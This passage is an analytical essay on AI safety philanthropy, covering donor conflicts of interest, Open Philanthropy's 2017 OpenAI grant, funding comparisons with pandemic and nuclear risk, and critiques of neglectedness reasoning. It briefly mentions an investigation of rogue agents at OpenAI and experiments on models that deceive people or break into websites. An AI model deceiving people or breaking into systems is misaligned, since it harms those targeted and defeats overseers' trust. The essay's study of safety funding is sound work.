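Grantees handle the risk in different ways. METR, which takes no money from AI companies, told Transformer that it also refuses gifts from anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it had turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policies on gifts from AI company employees at FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety or MIRI. Employees can easily bypass even a strict policy by accident if they give to a pooled fund that then supports the same grantee. To prevent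 this, a policy would need to cover the original source of the money, and the fund would have to disclose that source.

A funder can also avoid criticism by choosing mild critics. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. She says Coefficient Giving won't fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her claim is hard to test, since a funder who thought PauseAI's protests did harm would also refuse. Transformer printed her accusation even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is some evidence that Coefficient Giving tolerates criticism.

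The investigation that Redwood and METR researchers carried out at OpenAI is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because OpenAI is Anthropic's chief rival. A critical report about OpenAI does not hurt Anthropic's shareholders and may help them. An equally critical report on Anthropic by a group that Anthropic employees fund would be much more convincing.

Ties other than money can also compromise a reviewer. In late 2023 Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that the trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Christiano had a role in governing a company whose models his center's evaluations team had tested earlier that year. Experts who understand these systems are scarce, so a rule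 against every such tie might leave nobody qualified to do the work. Publishing the ties and adding a reviewer from outside the field would be more practical.

### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy tried to influence OpenAI from the inside. OpenAI was then a non-profit research lab that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years, about three times what the whole AI safety field received in 2017, and Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

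Open Philanthropy's grant was at first a substantial part of OpenAI's funding. Spread evenly, it came to $10 million a year, or about a fifth of the $51 million that OpenAI's non-profit spent in 2018. OpenAI no longer needed the money after 2019, when it set up a for-profit subsidiary, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, and the non-profit's recorded spending fell to $3.3 million.

The board seat had a longer effect. Karnofsky left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and investors backed him, he returned within days, and Toner left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out once the staff threatened to leave.

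In hindsight, Open Philanthropy's $30 million did little to control OpenAI and may have helped it grow. The money could have paid for several years of work at independent organisations, though in 2017 hardly any could have used that much. Open Philanthropy also couldn't have known how profitable language models would become, so the outcome alone doesn't prove the decision was bad. If OpenAI had stayed a small non-profit, a seat on its board might have been one of the best purchases in the field's history.

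The grant is nevertheless a poor model for today's donors. Open Philanthropy had influence because OpenAI needed money, and that need disappeared within about two years. A donor who wants to influence an AI company now should ask for something that outlasts the money, such as a contractual right for outside investigators to examine serious incidents.

### What happens if AI shares fall?

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares fall, the budget for auditing AI will shrink just as the case for auditing it gets stronger. In their first week on the market, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 three trading days later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* and the Straits Times. The 5% pledged to the Public Benefit Fund lost about $25 billion, more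 than thirteen times this year's philanthropic funding for AI safety.

Yet the same 5% was still worth about $70 billion. If the shares fell another 80%, it would be worth $14 billion, enough to pay for Redwood's and Epoch's current grants for more than 200 years. A crash would therefore threaten scrutiny mainly by changing what donors do. People who have just lost most of their wealth may postpone their gifts, and a struggling company may direct its fund towards causes that help its reputation.

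A fall in the shares may or may not strengthen the case for auditing, depending on its cause. If AI systems stop improving, the risk may fall too. But the price could also drop because customers switch to cheaper models that anyone can download and adapt, a threat Anthropic has warned about. Companies might then cut safety work to save money while powerful models spread more widely. A serious accident could also hit share prices just when the public most needs an independent account of what went wrong. TNW's argument holds in these last two cases, and they are the ones investigators should prepare for.

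Donors whose money comes from outside AI offer one protection. In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, so little of the roughly $100 million a year is likely to go to extinction risk. Two of the ten, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network, have also bought shares in Anthropic, as their leaders announced in Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024). These foundations are therefore not complete outsiders, though a small holding in a large, mixed endowment creates much less pressure than a fortune made up mostly of Anthropic stock.

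Multi-year grants are the easiest protection to arrange, and several grantees already have them. Redwood's savings kept it running through 2024. A grant paid in yearly instalments is less secure than a reserve, because the donor may not have the money when the next payment is due. Investigators would be safer receiving all the money in cash at the start, even if the total were smaller.

An endowment lasts longer than a ten-year fund but costs much more. Redwood currently spends roughly $35 million a year. Sustaining that indefinitely would take an endowment of $875 million, with 4% withdrawn annually, while ten years of funding would cost at most $350 million. The ten-year fund is better for donors who expect the most dangerous period to come within a decade. It should hold ordinary bonds or cash, since AI shares would fall at the worst time. Giving the money upfront means donors can't cut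 off a group that does poor work, but the group wouldn't be very independent if they could.

Public money depends least on what AI shareholders want. Government institutes can also get legal powers to demand information, which no charity has. However, Berger told Smith that the American and British institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and a government that wants its AI companies to win may not welcome bad news about them. He expects philanthropy to train people whom regulators can later hire. Governments could also charge AI companies a fee, much as Britain's financial regulator charges the firms it supervises, and let a public body choose the investigators. The companies then couldn't choose their critics or stop paying after a bad report.

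## How does AI safety funding compare with pandemic and nuclear risk funding?

Governments pay for most of the work on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but for very little AI safety work. AI safety therefore looks well funded by comparison when only philanthropy is counted, but usually looks poorly funded when public money is included. The ranking also depends on how likely each disaster is and on what counts as a disaster.

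### Pandemic preparedness

Nobody knows how much the world spends on preparing for pandemics. The National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025), a summary of a G20 panel's advice on pandemic finance, says this spending "is not well tracked" and calls for a yearly public count. The United States does publish usable figures for medical countermeasures (the vaccines, drugs, tests and equipment needed in a health emergency).

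ASPR (2026), the US health department's preparedness agency, estimates in a multiyear budget that countermeasures will need $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If funding stays flat, the agencies involved will have about $6.7 billion a year, leaving them $33.5 billion short over the five years. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that they want $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029 alone, or nearly $18 billion a year. But the request is closer to a wish list than a plan, because the agencies estimated their needs without weighing them against other priorities.

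Even the $6.7 billion figure is an imprecise measure of spending on pandemic preparedness. It includes defences against chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, and it probably omits most spending on detecting outbreaks and preparing hospitals.

Recently proposed cuts would affect some kinds of preparedness more than others. ASPR's operating plan (2026) allots the agency $3.69 billion for fiscal 2026, much of which probably pays for the same countermeasures. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes $3.3 billion, a cut of $355 million. A House bill would cut ASPR by only $44 million. According to R&D World, the bill would add money for the national stockpile but cut hospital preparedness by $237 million.

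The same bill would cut $1 billion from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which watches for outbreaks, leaving it with $8.1 billion. Some of that cut falls on programmes such as gun violence prevention. The Trump administration wanted only $5.485 billion for the CDC's core programmes in fiscal 2027, according to an updated report by the Congressional Research Service (2024), but that figure exaggerates the cut because the administration also wanted to move several programmes to other agencies.

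*Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025) reports that the CDC's workforce fell by 25%. Losing staff matters because a vaccine stockpile is much less useful if nobody notices the outbreak in time.

International estimates of pandemic funding mostly describe what the world needs to spend, not what it spends. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank put the total need at $31.1 billion a year, including a gap of at least $10.5 billion in international funding. REPPARE (2026), a report from the University of Leeds, calls the whole $31.1 billion the gap, which makes the shortfall look about three times as large. Earlier estimates of need ran from $1.6 billion to $43 billion, depending on the countries and activities they covered.

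REPPARE also notes that the G20 panel promised governments a return of 300 to one in its first report. There is good reason to distrust that figure, since a return that high would justify almost any budget.

The panel now recommends at least $15 billion a year in international funding, plus 0.1–0.2% of each country's GDP. For the United States, whose GDP is roughly $30 trillion, the GDP percentage would come to $30–60 billion a year.

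Actual international funding is far lower. The World Economic Forum's *Funding gaps threaten global health security, warns OECD* (2025) reports that the $10.5 billion need remained largely unmet. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) found that the Pandemic Fund, which helps countries prepare, had pledges for half of its $2 billion goal. The United States had pledged two-thirds of that money but might not pay it. The fund has granted just over $1.2 billion across three rounds, according to DevelopmentAid's *World better prepared for pandemics but gains remain fragile*.

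For philanthropy, the clearest figures come from Coefficient Giving. Its biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had passed $150 million by September 2026. These figures leave out the large health foundations. In 2022 the Gates Foundation and Wellcome each pledged $150 million to the five-year programme of CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines. Together, that is $60 million a year, almost as much as Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants in 2025. However, CEPI works on many diseases that could never threaten humanity's survival.

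### Nuclear risk

Nuclear philanthropy was already small when the MacArthur Foundation, one of its largest funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated private giving at about $47 million a year, including $15 million from MacArthur, using data from the Peace and Security Funders Group. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* says the withdrawal reduced the total to about $30 million, while Toma expected a total of $42 million.

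Longview Philanthropy probably accounts for the difference. Removing MacArthur's $15 million leaves $32 million, to which Toma adds the $10 million a year that Longview planned to give.

Nuclear giving had apparently been falling before MacArthur left. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, cites figures from the same funders' group in which giving fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. The real fall may have been less steep, because one large grant can inflate a single year and the later figures may be incomplete if funders reported late.

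New money has arrived only in small amounts. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* describes a two-year, $10.2 million programme led by the Carnegie Corporation. The programme drew nearly 500 applications, and the funders chose 12 (about 2.4%), worth $5.44 million in total, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Founders Pledge and Longview are members of the consortium, so Toma's forecast may already include some of this money.

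The Carnegie Corporation of New York calls itself the largest remaining philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It has given the field more than $160 million over four decades, not adjusted for inflation. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that amount to AI safety in August 2026.

Founders Pledge also thinks donors have chosen the wrong nuclear projects. The largest nuclear wars would be disproportionately worse than limited ones, so it wants more work on keeping a nuclear war from escalating after the first weapon is used. It says philanthropists have severely neglected this work, possibly for ideological reasons. If that is right, even $30 million overstates what donors spend on preventing a war that could destroy civilisation.

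The US government spends about 80 times as much on reducing nuclear risk as the remaining philanthropists do. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) puts the main non-proliferation account at $2.37 billion for fiscal 2026. The request for 2027 is $2.39 billion. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* gives $2.40 billion for 2025.

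The total has barely changed, but the 2027 request would move money from prevention towards emergency response. It would cut funding for securing nuclear material and catching smugglers by 26%, though part of this programme can continue on money left over from 2026. Funding for removing weapons-usable material from civilian sites would fall by 19%, while counterterrorism and incident response would get 29% more. Two international non-proliferation agencies also reportedly face limits on their US funding, although the State Department credits both with advancing national security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*).

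The account excludes spending by other governments and spending on nuclear weapons. Toma compares the $42 million from donors with $63.4 billion of annual US government spending. Someone who believes in deterrence could argue that part of the weapons budget prevents war. But a comparison that counted that part would also have to count what AI companies spend on more powerful models, if they say their own lead makes the world safer.

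### The totals side by side

| Field | Philanthropy | What it covers | Government | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1.5–1.9 billion (2026) | Expected commitments by the main funders; based mostly on Manifund and Coefficient Giving | $50–150 million a year | Rough guess for the British and American AI institutes |
| Pandemics | Over $150 million (2026, to September) | Biosecurity grants by Coefficient Giving only | About $6.7 billion a year (fiscal 2025–29, if funding stays flat) | US medical countermeasures, including some for other threats; calculated from ASPR |
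| Nuclear risk | About $30 million a year (after MacArthur's exit) | Private grants; Founders Pledge | $2.37 billion (fiscal 2026) | US non-proliferation, counterterrorism and incident response; Congressional Research Service |

Philanthropists give at least $1.5 billion to AI safety, about ten times what they give to pandemic risk and fifty times what they give to nuclear risk. Governments spend roughly 67 times as much on pandemic countermeasures as on AI safety, assuming they spend $100 million on AI safety. Philanthropy provides about 94% of total funding for AI safety, compared with 2% for pandemic risk and 1% for nuclear risk.

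The columns still aren't fully comparable. The AI figure is made up of commitments, whereas the government figures are yearly budgets. The pandemic and nuclear figures cover one government each. Adding other countries would raise them, probably by more than it would raise the AI figure.

### How likely is each disaster?

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated the chance of one within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics. These are one person's judgements, and Ord presented them as rough.

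Many more people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They were specialists in each risk and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast both catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for all causes combined. The specialists gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The table splits the forecasts by cause.

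| Estimate | Event and period | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Specialists | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Specialists | Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 1.8% | 4% |

The specialists' pandemic figures cover only engineered pathogens. They also come from very few people, because the organisers asked about pathogens in separate surveys before and after the main tournament. Fourteen biorisk experts answered before it and seven afterwards.

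Whether a risk is measured by mass deaths or by extinction matters most for nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave many survivors in the southern hemisphere, while some researchers think an AI system pursuing a goal that people obstructed might kill everyone.

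There are reasons to doubt both groups' forecasts. Specialists know more, but people who already fear a risk are more likely to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters have a measurable record, but only on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinction. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so the AI figures are especially dated. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a long 80,000 Hours interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, covers the disagreement between the two groups.

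The institute's later surveys cover one risk at a time. In one project, people worried about AI and sceptics disagreed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. They looked for questions whose answers might bring them together, and the best one would narrow the gap by an expected one percentage point. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction in that time.

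In a nuclear survey that the institute published in 2024, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear war killing at least 10 million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. These estimates aren't directly comparable with the older ones, because 10 million is just over a hundredth of the deaths that the tournament required for a catastrophe. The tournament is dated, but it applied the same two definitions to all three risks.

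### Money per percentage point of risk

Dividing a field's yearly spending by the probability of disaster gives the money spent per percentage point of risk. If returns are logarithmic and the three problems are equally tractable and equally bad, the next dollar does the most good in the field where this figure is lowest.

The calculation below uses philanthropic spending of $1.5 billion for AI, $150 million for pandemics and $30 million for nuclear risk. The last three columns add government spending of $100 million for AI, $6.7 billion for pandemics and $2.37 billion for nuclear risk. Results are in millions of dollars per percentage point, and the lowest in each group of three is in bold.

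| Estimate of risk | AI, philanthropy | Pandemics, philanthropy | Nuclear, philanthropy | AI, with government | Pandemics, with government | Nuclear, with government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 150 | **45** | 300 | **160** | 2,050 | 24,000 |
| Specialists, extinction | 500 | 150 | **55** | **530** | 6,850 | 4,360 |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 3,950 | 15,000 | **405** | **4,210** | 685,000 | 32,400 |
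| Specialists, catastrophe | 125 | 50 | **4** | **133** | 2,280 | 300 |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 704 | 83 | **8** | 751 | 3,810 | **600** |

If only philanthropic money is counted, AI safety is never the least funded field relative to its risk. Even with Ord's high estimate of AI risk, pandemic work gets less than a third as much money per percentage point of risk as AI safety does. When government money is included, AI safety is the least funded in every row except the last. Including government money therefore changes the ranking more often than switching between a high and a low estimate of AI risk does.

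If government money is included and the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is the superforecasters' 4%, AI safety is the least funded field relative to its risk when the chance of an AI catastrophe is above about 2.7%. The superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% is just below that threshold, and the specialists' 12% is far above it. If only philanthropy is counted, no estimate of AI risk could put AI safety last, because the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be 200% for its funding relative to risk to be as low as nuclear's.

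The ranking also depends on the year. The cautious count of AI philanthropy for 2025 was about $508 million, which would have made AI safety the least funded field in all five rows once government money was included. Growth in AI philanthropy in 2026 changed the last row.

Even that change may disappear if the comparison uses money spent instead of money committed. If grantees spent half of each year's commitments in that year and half in the next, they would spend about $1 billion in 2026. AI safety would then get about $520 million per percentage point in the last row, less than nuclear risk. The AI and nuclear figures in that row are too close to rank confidently.

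It is harder to decide how much government spending to count. Most of the $6.7 billion would be spent even if nobody worried about extinction, because it protects Americans from influenza, anthrax and other familiar threats. On Ord's estimates, pandemics would be less well funded than AI if under 6% of this budget reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe. That share seems low, since factories that can make a vaccine quickly would help against an engineered virus as well as a natural one. But masks and vaccines for familiar diseases may do little against a pathogen designed to get around them.

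The same objection applies to AI, since some of the philanthropic money for AI safety does little to reduce the risk of extinction. The total also excludes safety work inside AI companies. If that work costs $1 billion a year, including it would raise the AI figure, using Ord's estimates, from $160 million to $260 million per percentage point of risk, still far below the $2.05 billion for pandemics.

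Whether to count government money depends partly on what the donor wants to fund. Government spending counts if the donor wants to help guard nuclear material, because officials already do that job on a much larger budget. It is much less relevant if the donor wants someone to challenge official nuclear strategy. Toma argues that philanthropy provides a check on governments whose aims can conflict with the interests of humanity as a whole. For that kind of work, the 2.4% success rate at Carnegie's consortium is more informative than the $2.37 billion.

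The probabilities also describe the risk that remains after existing prevention work. Suppose inspectors and guards have kept the chance of nuclear terrorism low for decades. Dividing their budget by the small remaining risk would make them look overfunded, but cutting that budget could bring the risk back. So the calculation is a bad guide to what governments should cut, even if it gives a reasonable first guess about where to add money.

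Ord's 0.1% may also understate the value of nuclear work, because it counts only the existential catastrophes that nuclear war would cause directly. Toma cites Carl Robichaud of Longview, who argues that a nuclear war could make other disasters more likely, for example if frightened governments relied more heavily on AI or used biological weapons. If these indirect effects added another 0.5 percentage points of existential risk, philanthropic spending on nuclear risk would fall from $300 million to $50 million per percentage point, close to the figure for pandemics and a third of the figure for AI.

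### The $725 billion comparison

Advocates of more safety funding also compare it with the money going into AI itself. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). The total is probably higher now, because Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* reported a higher plan for Amazon in July 2026.

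The four companies planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, or between $380 and $480 for every dollar of philanthropic AI safety funding that year. The money also pays for Amazon's warehouses and for data centre capacity to answer customers' questions, store their files and run ordinary software, so the ratio doesn't compare capability spending with safety spending, although it is often described that way. If a fifth of the money went towards making AI more capable, that would be $145 billion, or about $97 for each dollar of the lower safety total.

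Other errors make the ratio too low. It omits researchers' pay, Chinese companies, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's own spending. Data centres also last for years, so research in 2026 uses equipment bought from earlier budgets as well as some of the new equipment. A proper comparison would set the pay and computing that companies use to develop new models in a year against the pay and computing used for safety work inside and outside the companies, but companies don't publish those figures in enough detail.

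The ratio is still evidence of how easily companies can outbid safety organisations for staff and chips. It also shows that the industry could afford much more safety work. One percent of $725 billion is $7.25 billion, nearly five times the cautious estimate of the philanthropic total for 2026. If heavy investment brings dangerous systems sooner, safety researchers also have less time, whatever their budgets.

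It is common to spend far more on making something than on making it safe. The United States spent $69.2 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, out of $118.8 billion for all nine nuclear-armed states, according to campaigners' estimates in Anadolu's Russian-language report *Расходы на ядерное оружие в мире достигли рекордных $118,8 млрд*. The US figure is about 29 times the country's non-proliferation budget. That ratio would fall if a new missile were delayed, even if no more uranium were secured.

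AI safety is underfunded if more money would buy enough extra safety to be worth the cost. The ratio of about 480 to one can't establish this, because it would be the same however much safety the money bought. If a few hundred mathematicians could make AI safe on paper, $1.5 billion a year would be plenty, but it might pay for only a few tests if testing each promising method took a training run as large as those of the leading companies.

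## Is AI safety still neglected?

AI safety is no longer neglected in the way it was in 2017. Parts of the field still get very little money, and an extra dollar there may do more good than in most other causes. But donors now need to estimate how much the work reduces the risk. When the whole field had $10.5 million a year, the case for giving was sound even on pessimistic assumptions about how much the work would reduce the risk.

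### How much less does the next dollar do?

Grantees will spend perhaps $1 billion in 2026, about 95 times the 2017 figure. The 2017 figure also included safety researchers at companies, and counting them in 2026 might add another $1 billion, raising the ratio to about 190. Strictly, the formula should use totals to date, but these give a similar answer. The field received about $22 million from 2014 to 2017, and funders committed at least $2.3 billion from 2023 to 2026.

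Other things being equal, the next dollar does roughly a hundredth as much good as a dollar did in 2017 if returns are logarithmic, as assumed in premise 4, or about a tenth as much under the square-root rule. Premise 4 is probably right that returns diminish, but nobody has measured which rule fits AI safety. Cotton-Barratt shows how one could, using medical research as an illustration. If investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, each 3% of extra investment adds about 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress to use in its place.

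Premise 3, that few resources go to this work, is now false by the standards of philanthropy, since donors give AI safety about fifty times what they give to nuclear risk. The premise is easier to defend if funding is compared with the size of the risk, because AI safety usually comes out as the least funded of the three fields when government money is included.

### What would make the case as strong as in 2017?

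To offset a hundredfold fall in neglectedness, the estimated risk multiplied by the usefulness of the work would have to be a hundred times higher than in 2017. Raising the estimated risk from 0.1% to 10% would be enough on its own, but someone who already put it at 10% could raise it at most tenfold, to certainty.

Safety work has probably become more useful since 2017, when researchers mostly had to speculate about systems that didn't exist. They can now run experiments on models that deceive people or break into websites. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a short essay of personal impressions, argues that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If that is right, alignment is tractable and the remaining problem is still serious. But it would be a very strong claim to say the work has become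 a hundred times more useful, and some of the progress came from companies rather than donors.

Timing makes the comparison less one-sided. Only the total spent before dangerous systems arrive counts, and a dollar from 2017 adds as much to it as a dollar from 2026. The older dollar was worth more only because its effects had more time to build. It could, for example, have trained a researcher who later trained five others.

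*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) recommends giving priority to risks that might come early, other things being equal, because more people will work on the later ones. Suppose the field has spent $2.5 billion by the end of 2026. If dangerous systems arrive at the end of 2028 and spending stays at $1.5 billion a year, the total by then will be $5.5 billion. If they arrive at the end of 2046, after twenty years at $10 billion a year, it will be $202.5 billion. On the logarithmic model, an extra dollar now does about 37 times as much in the 2028 case as in the 2046 case.

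If early arrival has become much more likely since 2017, that change can therefore offset much of the hundredfold loss. For example, a rise from 2% to 50% in the chance of arrival within a few years would offset the whole loss if the work had also become four times as useful. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving reports shorter but uncertain timelines, citing AI agents that write code and the revenue growth of AI companies. Short timelines don't strengthen the case for every grant, because they make some work, such as a ten-year research programme, useless.

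### Is money still what the field lacks?

Premise 2 is that useful work exists and that money can pay for more of it. The first part looks sound, because people learned things they didn't know from METR's measurements and the investigation at OpenAI. It is harder to show that such work has reduced the risk. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, one sceptic doubts that AI safety has affected government interest or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Another commenter replies that interpretability tools can already identify misaligned behaviour in simple cases. That is evidence that the tools are useful, but they lower the risk only if developers act on the results.

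The second part has become the weaker one. Coefficient Giving says that promising projects outnumber the people to work on them, and that limited staff time restricts its impact more than anything else. These statements don't show a shortage of money, though supporters of more funding often cite them. If researchers are scarce, extra money may mostly raise their pay. If grantmakers are scarce, good projects go unfunded even though a funder has the money, so giving that funder another million dollars may change little. A donor who pays for an overlooked project, or pays someone to look for such projects, could still achieve a lot.

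More staff can solve the second problem. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) describes a research team that grew from 38 people to 79 in two years. GiveWell expects its grants to rise from $418 million in 2025 to about $1 billion in 2026. It also lowered its cost-effectiveness minimum from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times, which may allow about $90 million of extra grants. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how much less GiveWell's marginal grants achieve as its budget grows, but no large AI safety funder publishes a comparable figure.

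The best-known AI safety organisations probably have little room for more funding. Epoch AI, for example, was looking for $3 million in January 2026 and by October had a grant worth almost $23 million a year. A small donation to Epoch would probably achieve much less now than in January.

### Which parts of AI safety still get little?

Nobody publishes a breakdown of AI safety funding by subfield or country, so the evidence on which areas are neglected is indirect. The case for neglect is clearest for small projects. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which specialise in them, expect to give about $12 million in total in 2026, less than 1% of philanthropic funding for AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project rejected more than nine in ten applicants, although its reviewers may have had good reasons for doing so.

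Work outside the United States and Britain also seems to receive little funding. Astralis, the only fund in Manifund's table that concentrates on Europe and Asia, had raised $60 million by August, at most 4% of the 2026 total. Other funders also support work there, so those regions' share of funding is higher. Canada's four research awards totalled $660,000 in their first year.

Campaigns to halt AI development are a third area that may be neglected, since Coefficient Giving doesn't fund PauseAI US. But funders may be avoiding these campaigns on purpose, so a donor would first need to decide whether the campaigns help.

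Any list of neglected areas goes out of date quickly. In 2024 a donor could reasonably have called rigorous alignment research neglected, but the $160 million grant to Resolution changed that within two years.

### Will companies and governments pay instead?

AI companies have good reasons to pay for some safety work, because a model that ignores instructions loses customers and one that breaks into other firms' computers attracts lawsuits. *Have we already lost?* (2026) offers the opinion that Anthropic alone now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. If so, donation-funded researchers account for a minority of the effort, and each additional one adds proportionately less to the total.

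The same essay warns that this concentration is dangerous if Anthropic is wrong about important questions or lets profit bias its judgement. Companies have little reason to pay for evidence that they should stop, or for outsiders who can say so. Governments have more reason, but Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Smith that they move too slowly, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Donors should therefore expect companies to fund much of the work that makes products reliable, and look for work whose results other potential funders might not welcome.

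More philanthropic money is also likely. If new AI wealth produced $16 billion a year in donations and 5% of it went to AI safety, the field would gain $800 million a year. That would raise its funding from $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion and, on the logarithmic model, cut the value of the next dollar by about a third. This gives donors a reason to act before the money arrives, particularly if they can help build organisations that will use it well.

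### Can anyone trust the risk estimates?

Some researchers reject premise 1 as donors usually state it. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no set of similar past events to learn from and no tested theory for calculating the risk, and their record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of their skill with extremely rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. On that view, money should go to addressing harms people can already observe and to making institutions more resilient.

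Sceptics are right that none of the numbers deserves much confidence, but that doesn't mean the risk is low. A donor who gives the specialists' 3% estimate a one in ten chance of being about right, and otherwise assumes no risk, should still act on a risk of 0.3%. That is close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, which would mean about 30 million deaths on average in a world of 8 billion people. Premise 1 therefore holds even if a donor heavily doubts the estimates. A better argument for sceptics is that nobody knows how to reduce a risk they understand so poorly, which is an objection to premise 2.

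### Is neglectedness the right test?

Some people who use the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness also criticise it. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* points out that its criteria overlap. A neglected problem may look important because nobody has solved it, and tractable because nobody has tried the promising approaches. The fact that few people work on the problem can then raise its score on all three criteria.

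A problem may also be neglected because other people have sensibly given up on it. This was a serious worry about AI safety in 2017, when most computer scientists avoided the field. The worry is weaker now that companies and governments fund similar work, though this funding doesn't show that anyone can align a superintelligence.

A more technical objection is that returns may not diminish. An Effective Altruism Forum entry (Pablo, 2022) reports that the philosopher William MacAskill and two colleagues think separate scores for tractability and neglectedness make most sense when returns diminish logarithmically. If every dollar does as much as the last, the size of the existing budget doesn't affect the value of a new donation. Returns can even increase. A campaign that has 45 of the 50 votes it needs may get more from its next $1 million than from all its earlier spending. The same could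 be true of a safety method that works only after a test on a very large model.

*Against neglectedness* proposes estimating the rate of diminishing returns directly, by comparing how much of a problem people had solved at several points in its history with what they had spent by then. The contribution of the next unit of resources is then

> (R + 1)^D − R^D

where R is the resources already used and D describes the returns. If D is 1, each unit contributes the same. If D is below 1 returns diminish, and if it is above 1 they increase. With D at 0.5, the next unit after 100 contributes about a tenth as much as the next unit after 1. This is a better method where the history exists, but for AI safety nobody can say what share of the problem researchers had solved in 2017 or have solved now.

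The most fundamental criticism is that donors care only about marginal value, so they should estimate it directly if they can. In *Evaluation frameworks*, Michael Dickens (2016) notes that people fund particular projects rather than whole causes. He recommends using the three criteria for a rough first look at a cause, then estimating each project's likely effect and adjusting for the strength of the evidence. Once a donor has that estimate, the size of the field's budget only helps show how far future results may fall short of past ones.

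Any cause can also look completely neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. "Proofs about debate between AI systems that design bridges" probably has no funding, but that doesn't make it a good use of money.

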